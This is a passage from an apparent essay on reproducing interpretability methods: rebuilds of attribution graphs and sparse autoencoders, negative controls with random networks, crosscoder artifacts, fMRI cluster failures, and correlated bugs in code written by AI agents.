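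This rebuild was useful, but the difference in results alone could not show whether the cause was Anthropic's bug, a different reading of the recipe, or other differences in training. The team found the problem by working through the formula.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for March 2024 lists earlier recommendations that no longer brought a meaningful improvement after other changes and bug fixes, so there was little left to reproduce. The earlier posts now refer readers to it for an updated view of ghost grads. A later recipe on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses neither ghost grads nor resampling, because less than 1 percent of features are dead at the end of training.

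### Several groups rebuild attribution graphs

The rebuilds of attribution graphs in 2025 involved more people and a much fuller description of the method. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model takes on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's 2025 paper, describes the method, which replaces some parts of the model with a more interpretable component called a transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a component's output from that component's input instead of reproducing the input. A per-layer transcoder does this for one layer, while each feature in a cross-layer transcoder can also contribute to the outputs of all later layers. The method then calculates how strongly the active features affect each other and the model's answer, and prunes the weaker effects.

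*The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode, describes the rebuilds. EleutherAI released its own library, and Goodfire wrote a version for internal use. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme worked with Decode to create a third library, Circuit Tracer (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), so it was not an outside rebuild.

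The groups tried cross-layer and per-layer transcoders, three families of activation function, extra connections that bypass the features, and lighter or heavier pruning. Most of these choices mattered less than the choices in circuit testing. Cross-layer transcoders generally captured more of the model's computation than per-layer ones, though not dramatically more, and all three activation families gave reasonable results. If a description had left the activation function open, two teams could have chosen differently without much harm.

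One problem arose only because the groups used GPT-2, whose activations are unusually large at the first token. This property, which also exposed the error in ROME, distorted the scores, so the groups put an end-of-text marker in front of every prompt and left the marker out of the calculation. Someone who rebuilt the method for GPT-2 without this step could get different scores from the same equations.

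Lindsey and colleagues report that the rebuilds reproduced many of the original findings. For example, Google's small model Gemma 2 2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" by activating features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin". Other paths lead directly from Dallas to Austin. Anthropic had found similar intermediate steps in the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku.

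This agreement is about the general picture, not particular connections. The groups mostly studied smaller models than Anthropic had, and often different ones from each other. Neuronpedia, a website where researchers share such graphs, lists as examples Goodfire's graph of GPT-2 small and EleutherAI's graph of a four-layer model. Because the models differ, nobody can compare these graphs connection by connection. If the two groups had interpreted a pruning rule differently, the effect would have looked like a difference between the models.

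Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes one of the rebuilds in detail. Goodfire wrote its own code to build and prune the graphs, and used a simpler activation function than Anthropic's. Its best transcoder had 79 active features on average and a token accuracy of 59 percent, which Goodfire called consistent with the published results. Because Anthropic had used other models, this comparison could reveal a large error but not a subtle difference.

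Goodfire then examined how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible answer is a number above 11. The 2023 study mentioned earlier had found neurons that promote years later than the one in the prompt. A neuron adds one vector to the network's running total, but a feature in a cross-layer transcoder adds a separate vector at each of several layers. The older method had never needed to specify how to combine several vectors, so Goodfire had to choose a way to do this when repeating the analysis, and it summed them.

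The results only partly matched those of the earlier study. Goodfire found features that promote later years, but some promoted large numbers almost regardless of the year in the prompt, and others worked only for a narrow range of years. One feature promoted even numbers after an odd year, which does not help with this task. Goodfire suggests several possible reasons for the difference. It selected features from a single prompt, while the earlier study combined many, and the older analysis may not suit transcoders. Further experiments would be needed to tell whether the difference comes from the model, the transcoder or one of these choices.

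The groups worked together. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, praises Anthropic for spending considerable time helping other organisations "to understand and properly implement their work". Four teams split up the work of developing and testing eleven types of transcoder, partly to avoid duplicating effort. Collaborating was a sensible way to improve the method quickly, and the many variants revealed which design choices matter. But it also removed most of the chance that a group would misread Anthropic's description and so show that it was unclear.

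### Separating choices from noise

When two rebuilds produce different circuits, the difference may come from the prompts rather than from how the teams read the description. Each team runs its program on a limited set of prompts, and a different set would have given a somewhat different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured both effects in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first released in October 2025.

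They used fast approximations of activation patching on three tasks: the name-completion task, the year task, and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. They ran these on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama with one billion parameters, and compared the resulting circuits by their overlap:

overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one circuit

Two circuits with 20 connections each that have 10 in common therefore have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33.

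To measure noise, Méloux and colleagues kept the program the same and changed the prompts. They first made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, allowing repeats. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.561, but this method exaggerates the effect of sampling because each new dataset contains, on average, only about 63 percent of the original prompts. The average overlap was 0.790 with new prompts from the same source and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. The 0.790 figure is probably the best guide to the noise between two teams that each collect their own prompts.

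They then kept the data the same and changed the settings. On the year task in one of the Llama models, they changed how the program combined scores across prompts and which activity it used as a replacement. The overlap with a reference circuit fell to 0.086. The two circuits had 10 and 28 connections and shared only three. Yet they matched the full model about equally well, with one giving a different answer on 20 percent of prompts and the other on 19 percent. Two teams could therefore report almost completely different mechanisms with similar scores to support them.

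On the name-completion task, another change of settings reduced the overlap to 0.071. That comparison is weaker evidence about which connections matter, because those circuits gave a different answer from the full model on at least about 70 percent of prompts and so barely explained its behaviour.

These are the most extreme cases. Across the six alternative settings in the published results for this model, overlap with the reference circuit averaged about 0.31 on both the year and name tasks and 0.71 on the verb task. All three averages are below the 0.79 for new prompts, so changing the settings generally altered the circuits more than changing the data did. The comparison is rough because the 0.79 is an average over all three models, and the Llama circuits were less stable than GPT-2's.

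Some of the noise comes from the network itself. Even when Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small exactly, the effect varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. With fast approximations, the variation was larger than the average effect. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the versions found on at least 100 redrawn datasets have an average overlap above 0.8. Rebuilders could use the same calculation to interpret a disagreement. If each team's own circuits overlap by 0.8 when it redraws the data, but the two teams' circuits overlap by only 0.1, noise is an unlikely explanation and the teams should compare their settings and code.

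Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, removed sampling noise by pruning the same finished attribution graph with nine pairs of thresholds, each with one threshold for features and one for connections. The resulting circuits overlapped by an average of only 0.33 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.35 in a small Llama model. Parekh chose the thresholds to prune different parts of the graph, so circuits from two teams making ordinary choices might differ less.

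Much of this disagreement concerns weak connections. The connections that survived all nine prunings formed a circuit about one-fortieth the size of all nine circuits combined, but accounted for 81 percent of the total influence in the Gemma graphs and 89 percent in the Llama graphs. Two teams with very different diagrams may therefore agree about the strongest effects, and should compare those before concluding that one of them is wrong.

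### How gaps stay hidden

Rebuilds reveal a gap in a method's description only if the rebuilders fill it in different ways. If a share q of programmers reads a sentence one way and the rest read it another way, two independent teams will disagree about it with probability 2q(1 − q). That probability is 50 percent when programmers are evenly split, 18 percent when nine in ten read the sentence the same way, and 2 percent when 99 in 100 do. More teams help, but when nine in ten programmers share a reading, the chance that at least one of five teams differs from the others is still only 41 percent.

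Researchers in a small field are likely to read many sentences in a method's description the same way, because they learn from the same tutorials and often use the same software. Méloux and colleagues, for example, relied on one public library and its default settings except where they were testing alternatives. Two teams that do this share choices that neither made consciously. Their agreement may be reassuring about everything else, but the description still leaves those choices open for the next person who writes a program from scratch.

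Consulting the original authors makes rebuilders even more alike. Miller and colleagues thank Arthur Conmy, the lead author of the paper on Automatic Circuit Discovery, for help in understanding and reproducing that work. Such help saves time and prevents criticism based on a misunderstanding. But if an author explains how to read an unclear sentence, the rebuild can no longer show that other readers would misread it. In the Project on Diverse Software, some faults came to light because teams interpreted unclear requirements differently.

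If someone rebuilding a method has to ask how it works, the question is still evidence of a gap in the description, even once it is answered. Interpretability researchers could publish the questions they receive and correct the description, much as Knight and Leveson shared such answers with every programmer in their experiment. An answer given only in a private email will make the rebuild match the original but leave the paper unclear.

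Tuning a program until it reproduces the published number does more damage, because it can hide coding errors as well as gaps in the method's description. Suppose the description leaves four choices open, each with two options, so there are 16 versions of the program. Suppose also that the rebuilder's code contains an error, and that each version has an independent 10 percent chance of landing close to the published score by luck. The probability that at least one version matches is then 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 percent. A rebuilder who tries all 16 and reports only the match will probably seem to have confirmed the result, even though the code is faulty.

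The published number may itself be wrong. Anthropic's early results with ghost grads came from a program with a bug. Someone trying to match them with a correct program could have come closer by choosing another setting that happened to have the same effect as the bug, and might then have called the replication a success.

Rebuilders can avoid this by recording how they read each unclear passage, and saving their first result, before they contact the authors or look at the published number. They can still ask for help and adjust the settings afterwards. The first result shows what a reader can get from the description alone, and each later change shows which missing detail made a difference. Hiding the published number is not enough if rebuilders can read the original code. The AI agent that repeated studies for Bai and colleagues had no number to aim for, but it could see in the code how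 every choice left open by the description had been made.

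## What happens when every rebuild follows the same mistaken specification?

Rebuilders who work only from the description will reproduce a mistake that it states clearly, even if they record every choice and make no coding errors. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, such mistakes set a lower limit on failures that adding versions cannot reduce. Interpretability researchers have nevertheless found several in popular methods, often with a negative control, which runs the tool on a case where it should find nothing. The usual control is a network with random weights, which has the same structure as the trained network but has learned nothing.

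*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 negative control in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis indicated that parts of its brain responded to the people's emotions. The paper gives a similar example from interpretability, in which a small classifier used the activations of a language model with random weights to predict, with some success, whether a film review was positive. A researcher who did this with a trained model might report that the model works out the sentiment, when the experiment shows only that a classifier can predict the sentiment from the model's activations. The paper calls this a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, which makes it a specification-level error.

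### Saliency maps that ignore the network

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network's decision. The simplest version is the gradient, which gives the change in the network's score S for a class, such as "bird", when a pixel x changes slightly:

map(x) = ∂S/∂x

Plain gradient maps look noisy, and several later methods produce cleaner pictures. One of them is Guided Backpropagation. Like the ordinary gradient, it works backwards from the score to the image, but it sets negative values to zero at each unit. If a value of −2 reaches an active unit, the ordinary gradient passes on −2 and Guided Backpropagation passes on 0. The resulting picture often shows a crisp outline of the object, which looks like a sensible explanation of how the network recognised it.

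In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They randomised the weights of Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output. The maps from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM changed. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, and from its combination with GradCAM, did not change, however much of the network was random.

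In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels but could only guess on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, although these networks had learned no connection between digits and labels.

The maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Adebayo and colleagues explain why using a one-layer network. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the units around it are active. In a uniform part of the image the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant, but at an edge the pattern of active units changes and so does the gradient. The map therefore outlines objects even if the weights are random.

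For some methods, the result also depended on how people compared the maps. Integrated gradients, for example, roughly multiplies the gradient by the image, so the outline of a bird stayed visible even after many layers had become random. But the positive and negative values were scrambled, and the signed correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. Someone who looked only at the strength of each pixel, ignoring its sign, would have missed the change.

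A faithful rebuild of Guided Backpropagation would have reproduced the problem. The rule is clear and deterministic, so two correct programs produce the same image of the bird from the same network. Their images would also match on a random network, but nobody would notice the fault unless they thought to test one.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions the test, arguing that its outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a good explanation and an edge detector will both highlight that object. The paper therefore uses pictures with two objects, only one of which determines the label. On these pictures, Guided Backpropagation passed the test, highlighting the right object and giving a visibly different map for a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the outcome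 also depends on how the tester randomises the weights. In its experiments, however, every method that left the gradients unmodified reacted to randomisation. This fits the original finding, since Guided Backpropagation modifies the gradients.

The two-object result shows that Guided Backpropagation maps carry some information about the network, so it would be wrong to read the 2018 result as showing that the method ignores the network on every image. The two-object result doesn't justify using these maps on ordinary photographs, where the user can't tell how much of the outline comes from the network. It also shows that a negative control's specification can be wrong in the same way as a tool's.

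### Plausible features from random networks

A sparse autoencoder's features are supposed to be concepts that the network has learned to represent. Nobody has a list of the true concepts, so researchers often judge an autoencoder by how well the automatic descriptions of its features work. In a test called fuzzing, a language model is given texts with certain tokens marked and uses a feature's description to judge whether those tokens activate it.

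Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the normal models and on three random versions of each:

- the model as it was before any training
- the model with every weight replaced by a random number, drawn to match the mean and variance of the trained weights
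- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the input and output) left in place

They also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token, so a word never looked the same twice. The descriptions should be useless for this version.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise version scored close to chance, which shows that the test can give a bad score. In the smallest models, the random networks scored relatively low, and earlier work on single-layer models had found a clear gap between trained and random networks. A researcher who tried the negative control only on a small model could therefore have concluded that the test was sound.

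The scores are probably high because a random network still represents each word consistently. The word "Fest" in "Comic Fest" always enters the network as the same vector, and some trace of it survives the random layers. An autoencoder can learn a feature for that trace, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, which the common scores do not measure. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, which suggests more abstract features, but stayed low in random models.

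The autoencoder may have described the random network correctly, since such a network preserves information about words and may even make it sparser. Heap and colleagues mention this possibility and say they don't claim that autoencoders miss what trained networks learn. They first gave their paper a title saying that sparse autoencoders can interpret random transformers, but in the present title they criticise only the metrics. Even if the autoencoder's description is correct, a high score doesn't show that the network learned a concept.

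A second team that wrote its own autoencoder and scoring program would also have got high scores on trained models, so there would have been no discrepancy to investigate. The scores would even have been correct, in the sense that the descriptions do predict when the features are active.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on activations from Gemma 2 2B and other models. Instead of randomising the network, they kept part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. If the usual tests measure how well an autoencoder has learned the network's concepts, these restricted versions should do much worse than normal ones. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a classifier had to recognise a concept from the autoencoder's features, and 0.73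 against 0.72 when the test was to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

Most of these near-ties come from the mildest restriction, which let a feature's direction rotate by up to about 37 degrees from its random start and so left room for a fair amount of learning. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62, and the autoencoder reproduced 58 percent of the variance in the activations instead of 85 percent. The tests can therefore detect that something is missing. Still, a dictionary of more than 70,000 random directions does surprisingly well, partly because some of them will match a concept by chance. A separate test on artificial data with planted features also showed that an autoencoder can reconstruct its data well without learning the right features. Like Heap and colleagues, Korznikov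 and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations and not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

### Eighty-five perfect circuits

Researchers who find a circuit usually present it as the mechanism behind a behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual criteria pick out only one. They trained a tiny network, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output, to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this, including

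(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The two formulas always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. Explaining the network requires stating which steps it uses and which units carry them out.

The network was small enough that Méloux and colleagues could test every circuit. They ran each one without the rest of the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the units of each of these 85 circuits as logic gates that fit the units' activity, and found 535.8 per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.

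They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with a formula and looking for units that could represent its intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the formula, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the two still gave the same answer. They tried only two formulas and found 159 matches with a perfect score, some for each formula.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. No network in the size experiment had exactly one circuit interpretation. In their later statistical study, Méloux and colleagues add that the 2025 experiments found incompatible circuits even in networks that behave randomly, so the criteria also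 fail a negative control.

Rebuilds would give confusing evidence here. If two teams both write a search that tries circuits in the same order and stops at the first perfect one, they will report the same circuit and seem to confirm each other. If each team instead picks one of the 85 perfect circuits at random, they will agree about once in 85 attempts, and each may suspect the other of an error. In both cases, comparing the two circuits would not reveal the remaining perfect ones, so someone has to search for them deliberately.

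One reply is that explanations do not have to be unique. Several may be equally useful if each predicts what the network will do and helps people control it, and Méloux and colleagues consider this position reasonable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) goes further, arguing that interpretations can't be unique because people can describe the same circuit at different levels of detail. That is true, but it does not explain the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues held the goal and the type of explanation fixed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that many incompatible circuits remain even among the smallest ones that work, so preferring the simplest explanation does not leave just one either.

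A better objection is that a network with a handful of units may not resemble a language model. Four papers from 2026 bear on this:

- *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the size of the network that some very different ones must produce nearly the same output. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, nearly the same output is enough to give the same answer. The proof shows that such circuits exist but not how often a search will find them.
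- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for a fixed task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The resulting circuits had different parts but were functionally interchangeable.
- *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis, using the library that Miller and colleagues released with their study of faithfulness scores. Its circuits were not interchangeable.
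- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

The second and third results may both be right, because one paper changed the inputs and the other changed the method. If so, two teams that use the same settings on different prompts may find circuits that differ only superficially, while teams that choose different settings may be describing different things. The last result doesn't directly conflict with the proof, because the proof concerns sets of connections and the experiment concerns small groups of neurons. It is still somewhat surprising, since a bigger margin should leave more room for approximate circuits. Together the papers suggest that the problem persists in real language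 models, though it may be much milder there than in the XOR network.

### Features that seem to belong to one model

Developers usually make a chat assistant by giving a base model further training. A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that is meant to show what this training changed. It reads the activations of both models on the same text and produces one list of feature strengths for the two of them. Each feature j has two vectors, though. One helps to reconstruct the base model's activations and the other the chat model's. Researchers at Anthropic, who introduced the method in 2024, compared the lengths of the two vectors:

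Δ = ½ × [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

A feature whose base and chat vectors are equally long has Δ = 0.5. If its base vector has length zero, Δ is 1, and the natural conclusion is that the chat model learned the concept during its extra training.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this conclusion is often wrong. To keep the number of active features low, the original method adds a penalty for each feature, equal to its strength f multiplied by the combined length of its two vectors:

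penalty = f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

The penalty can shrink a vector to zero. Suppose that, in one dimension, a concept contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activations and 0.4 to the base model's, the feature strength is 1, and the penalty weight is 0.8. For a contribution a, training minimises (a − d)² + 0.8d over the vector's length d, which gives d = a − 0.4, or zero if that is negative. The chat vector gets a length of 0.6 and the base vector a length of 0, so Δ = 1. With the true contributions, Δ would be 0.8, which is below the 0.9 that Minder and colleagues require for a "chat-only" feature.

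The penalty also doesn't favor representing a shared concept with one feature over splitting it into two. Suppose both models represent a concept equally, with vectors of length 1. A single shared feature has a penalty of f × (1 + 1) = 2f. Two separate features, one for each model, have penalties of f each, for the same total of 2f. Training can therefore produce either solution, and the second makes the concept appear unique to the chat model. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

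To find out how common these problems were, Minder and colleagues measured how well each chat-only feature's chat vector could explain the base model's activations. For Gemma 2 2B, the original method produced 3,176 chat-only features, and most of them were present in the base model too. They then trained a crosscoder without the penalty, using a rule called BatchTopK that keeps the strongest features in each batch of text and switches off the rest. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the same test.

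In a second experiment, Minder and colleagues tested whether the features affected the chat model's behaviour. They added chosen features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the output came to the real chat model's. They focused on the first few words of each answer, where the two models differ most. With BatchTopK, the half of the selected features with the highest Δ closed 50 percent of the gap, and the other half closed 6 percent. With the original penalty, the features with the highest Δ did no better than the rest.

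In this case there is direct evidence that rebuilds repeat the error. Minder and colleagues reproduced it when they replicated Anthropic's experiment on an open model, and they found similar effects in crosscoders that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently in 2024. The two groups may have shared some code or ideas, but that would hardly matter, because any program that applies the penalty correctly will produce the same error.

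Minder and colleagues still recommend crosscoders, with the new training rule. The original version captured the difference between the models about as well as the new one, since using all the features closed 78 percent of the early gap in both versions. However, it misidentified which features belonged to which model. Minder and colleagues' evidence comes mainly from the middle layers of small models, and the new version still cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations. It is also unknown how well a partly random crosscoder would score. Korznikov and colleagues say their test would apply to crosscoders, but they did not run it.

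A simple negative control would be to train a crosscoder on two copies of the same model, where every model-specific feature is false by definition. This could expose shared concepts that training had split in two. It would probably not reveal shortened vectors, because each concept is equally strong in both copies.

### Three brain-imaging packages with similar assumptions

Brain imaging provides an example with much more widely used software. Functional MRI records signals linked to blood flow at many points in the brain. Researchers often look for clusters of neighbouring points with a strong signal. Random noise also produces clusters, so the software has to calculate how large a cluster must be for noise to be an unlikely explanation.

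In 2016, Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested three separately developed packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, with a negative control. They analysed scans of healthy people at rest as if the people had been doing a task at particular times. Any group effect in this analysis is false. The packages should have reported false effects in 5 percent of analyses, but in the worst cases they did so in up to 70 percent.

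All three implementations relied on similar assumptions about noise. Under these assumptions, the similarity between the noise at two points falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve, and the curve is the same throughout the brain. In real scans the similarity extends further, so noise produces larger clusters than the calculation allows for. A fourth team that implemented the same theory correctly would have had the same problem.

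Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson also found a coding bug in AFNI that was about 15 years old. It made the program underestimate how much of the brain it was searching, so it accepted clusters that were too small. AFNI's developers fixed it in 2015, before the study came out. A comparison with a correct implementation of the same calculation could have caught this bug. But the bug cannot explain the main result, because SPM and FSL did not contain it and also reported too many false clusters. Press reports often confused the two problems and blamed everything on a software bug.

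The study originally said that its results called some 40,000 published studies into question, but the authors later corrected this to "a number of" studies. In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) answered critics of their experimental designs with further tests and estimated that at least 10 percent of functional MRI studies had used the most problematic form of the method.

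Others disputed how far the problem reached. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* points out that tests based on the height of a peak worked properly in the same study. Tests based on the size of a cluster failed only when researchers set a low threshold for including points in it, and the paper argues that this weakness was well known and follows from the theory. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster failure*, add that the results depend heavily on the resolution to which the software converts the scans, a factor the 2016 study had not discussed.

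These replies narrow the problem to certain settings, but they give no reason to think that comparing the packages would have revealed it, because the packages applied the same kind of approximation under conditions where it doesn't hold. If specialists already knew of the weakness, the case is more worrying in one respect, because many users of all three packages evidently did not.

### Does the rebuild or the rebuilder's scepticism find the flaw?

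Joseph Miller, who led the 2024 study of faithfulness scores, gives the best reason to think rebuilding can expose a mistaken design. Miller reimplemented other researchers' circuit experiments exactly, and says doing so makes people much more likely to notice both bugs and poor design choices. In Miller's experience, many AI safety papers contain important problems of both kinds, and most of these problems go unnoticed.

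Someone can rerun a circuit test without thinking about the activity that replaces the ablated parts, but whoever writes the test has to put in a particular value and may start to wonder whether any value is right. Miller mainly wanted to create a library, so the criticism may have come partly from the programming. Google DeepMind's team likewise found the weakness in ghost grads by working through the formula during a rebuild.

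In these examples, the close attention that rebuilding requires exposed the weakness, which matching outputs would not have revealed. A team that stops once the outputs match learns much less, and the crosscoder is an example of how easily this can happen. Kissane and colleagues trained crosscoders with the original penalty before Minder and colleagues did, but Minder and colleagues described the two faults. They had noticed that many chat-only features were hard to interpret, and they asked whether a vector of length zero really meant that the base model lacked the concept.

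Sceptics can also find specification-level errors without rebuilding the tool. Heap and colleagues used existing programs for training and scoring autoencoders and added a set of random networks. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson ran other people's software on scans of resting brains. The developers of the three packages must have known their own code in great detail, but that did not prevent the problem. On this evidence, rebuilding is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a specification-level error, though it probably helps.

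It is hard to say how much rebuilding a method helps researchers notice flaws in its design, because Miller's account is one person's experience and people who volunteer to rebuild a method may be more sceptical to begin with. An experiment could separate the effect of rebuilding from the effect of scepticism. One group of researchers would rebuild a method with instructions only to reproduce its results, a second would rebuild it and look for design flaws, and a third would look for flaws using the original code.

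Until somebody does this, it makes sense to ask rebuilders for more than a matching number. They could list the design choices they found doubtful and run the finished tool on random networks, which usually takes little compute. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, several kinds of control need no more than one run of the network. With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(20 + 1), or 0.048, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

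The paper also calls such a test a low bar, and the head scorer shows why. In a network with random weights, the margin between the right and the wrong name averages about zero with or without any given head, so the scorer correctly gives every head a score of about zero. It passes the test but still underrates the name-movers in GPT-2 small. Backup heads cause that error, and a random network has none, so the test cannot reveal it.

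## Are rebuilds written by AI agents independent?

Few people rebuild interpretability tools, because the work is slow. AI coding agents can make it much faster. A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it write, run and debug programs on its own, and a researcher can have dozens of agents implement the same description at once. How much dozens of versions add over two depends on how often different agents make the same mistake. Two studies from mid-2026 measured this on ordinary programming problems, and other studies have given agents interpretability work.

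### Sixteen programs that failed on the same inputs

In June 2026, Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 missile experiment with AI agents in place of students. They ran 23 language models, each in one of five coding agents such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and had each model write the program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust, for 69 attempts in all. Like the students, the agents received the specification, worked examples and a comparison function, but no advice on how to solve the problem. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to be included, and 48 did. Of the other 21 attempts, twelve produced no usable program, five crashed and four gave a wrong answer.

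Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of their own reference program, which they had checked with 82 tests. Twenty-seven programs never failed. The students did worse, with only six programs that never failed. But the failures of the other 21 programs overlapped, with at least two failing together on 429 inputs, while Knight and Leveson's formula predicts 115.36 if failures are independent. Shape of Code recalculated the results for each language and got slightly different counts but reached the same conclusion.

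The 429 observed coincidences are 3.7 times the 115 expected, compared with ten times in 1986, but this ratio understates how alike the programs were. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, more than all the others combined, and accounts for about 85 of the expected coincidences. The observed count also includes each input only once, whether two or sixteen programs failed on it.

Sixteen of the 21 faulty programs failed on exactly the same inputs, although they came from different agents and together covered all three languages. This follows from the pairwise comparisons, which found 121 pairs with identical failures. If program A matches B and B matches C, then A also matches C, so matching programs form groups. With 21 faulty programs, the only way to get 121 matching pairs is a group of 16, which gives 120 pairs, and a group of two, which gives one.

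### The wrong circle

The main shared fault was in two of the fifteen conditions, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that encloses the points and compares its radius with the given one. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. The two circles are the same if the points form a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees. Otherwise, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the third point lies inside it.

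For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) are nearly in a straight line. The smallest circle around them has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this fault outputs that they don't.

The fault affected about 419 of the million inputs, so a program that contains it has a 92 percent chance of passing 200 random tests (0.999581²⁰⁰).

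Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification when they summarize their contributions. But in their detailed analysis, they treat the circle fault as an implementation error and find a real ambiguity only in the angle conditions. The detailed analysis is more convincing, because the condition that three points fit inside a circle has only one meaning. The agents made the same mistake in carrying out a clear instruction, as some of the students did in 1986 with three points on a line.

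### When voting works and when it doesn't

Ron and colleagues also calculated the results of majority voting for all 17,296 possible sets of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a majority vote of three, and 11,844 of the sets never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful.

Much of the improvement comes from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs average about 173 failures. Voting tended to remove either all failures or hardly any. The sets that failed averaged about 416 failures, and the worst failed 419 times. If two of a set's three programs belong to the group of sixteen, the majority repeats the circle fault every time it matters. This happens in 4,400 sets, about a quarter of the total. If failures were independent, the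 average set would have failed only about 0.3 times in a million inputs.

Someone checking a tool would more likely compare two versions than take a vote. Suppose a researcher has one of the sixteen programs and picks a second at random from the other 47. There is a 15/47 (32 percent) chance that the second has exactly the same failures, in which case comparing the two will not reveal them. If the second program is correct, the two disagree on about one random input in 2,400, so the researcher has to run several thousand inputs to be fairly sure of seeing a difference.

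The choice of agent mattered too. None of the eleven Codex programs that passed the entry tests failed on any input. Someone using only Codex would not have needed voting, but they could not have known this without a reference program.

The agents attempted each combination only once, and it is unclear how much the results would change if they tried again. The specification is also decades old and public, so several models could have learned the same shortcut from similar solutions in their training data. Ron and colleagues list shared training data as a possible reason for common errors.

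### Mixing models, languages and prompts

The missile program is a single problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) used 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve models attempted each problem in five languages with three styles of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model tried five times per language and prompt style, so the twelve models together wrote 900 programs per problem. Nogueira and colleagues discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 more tests.

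On ordinary inputs, about 66 percent of the pairs failed together significantly more often than independence predicts. On extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values, the share rose to 72 percent. Some tests are harder than others, and in Eckhardt and Lee's model that alone causes dependence.

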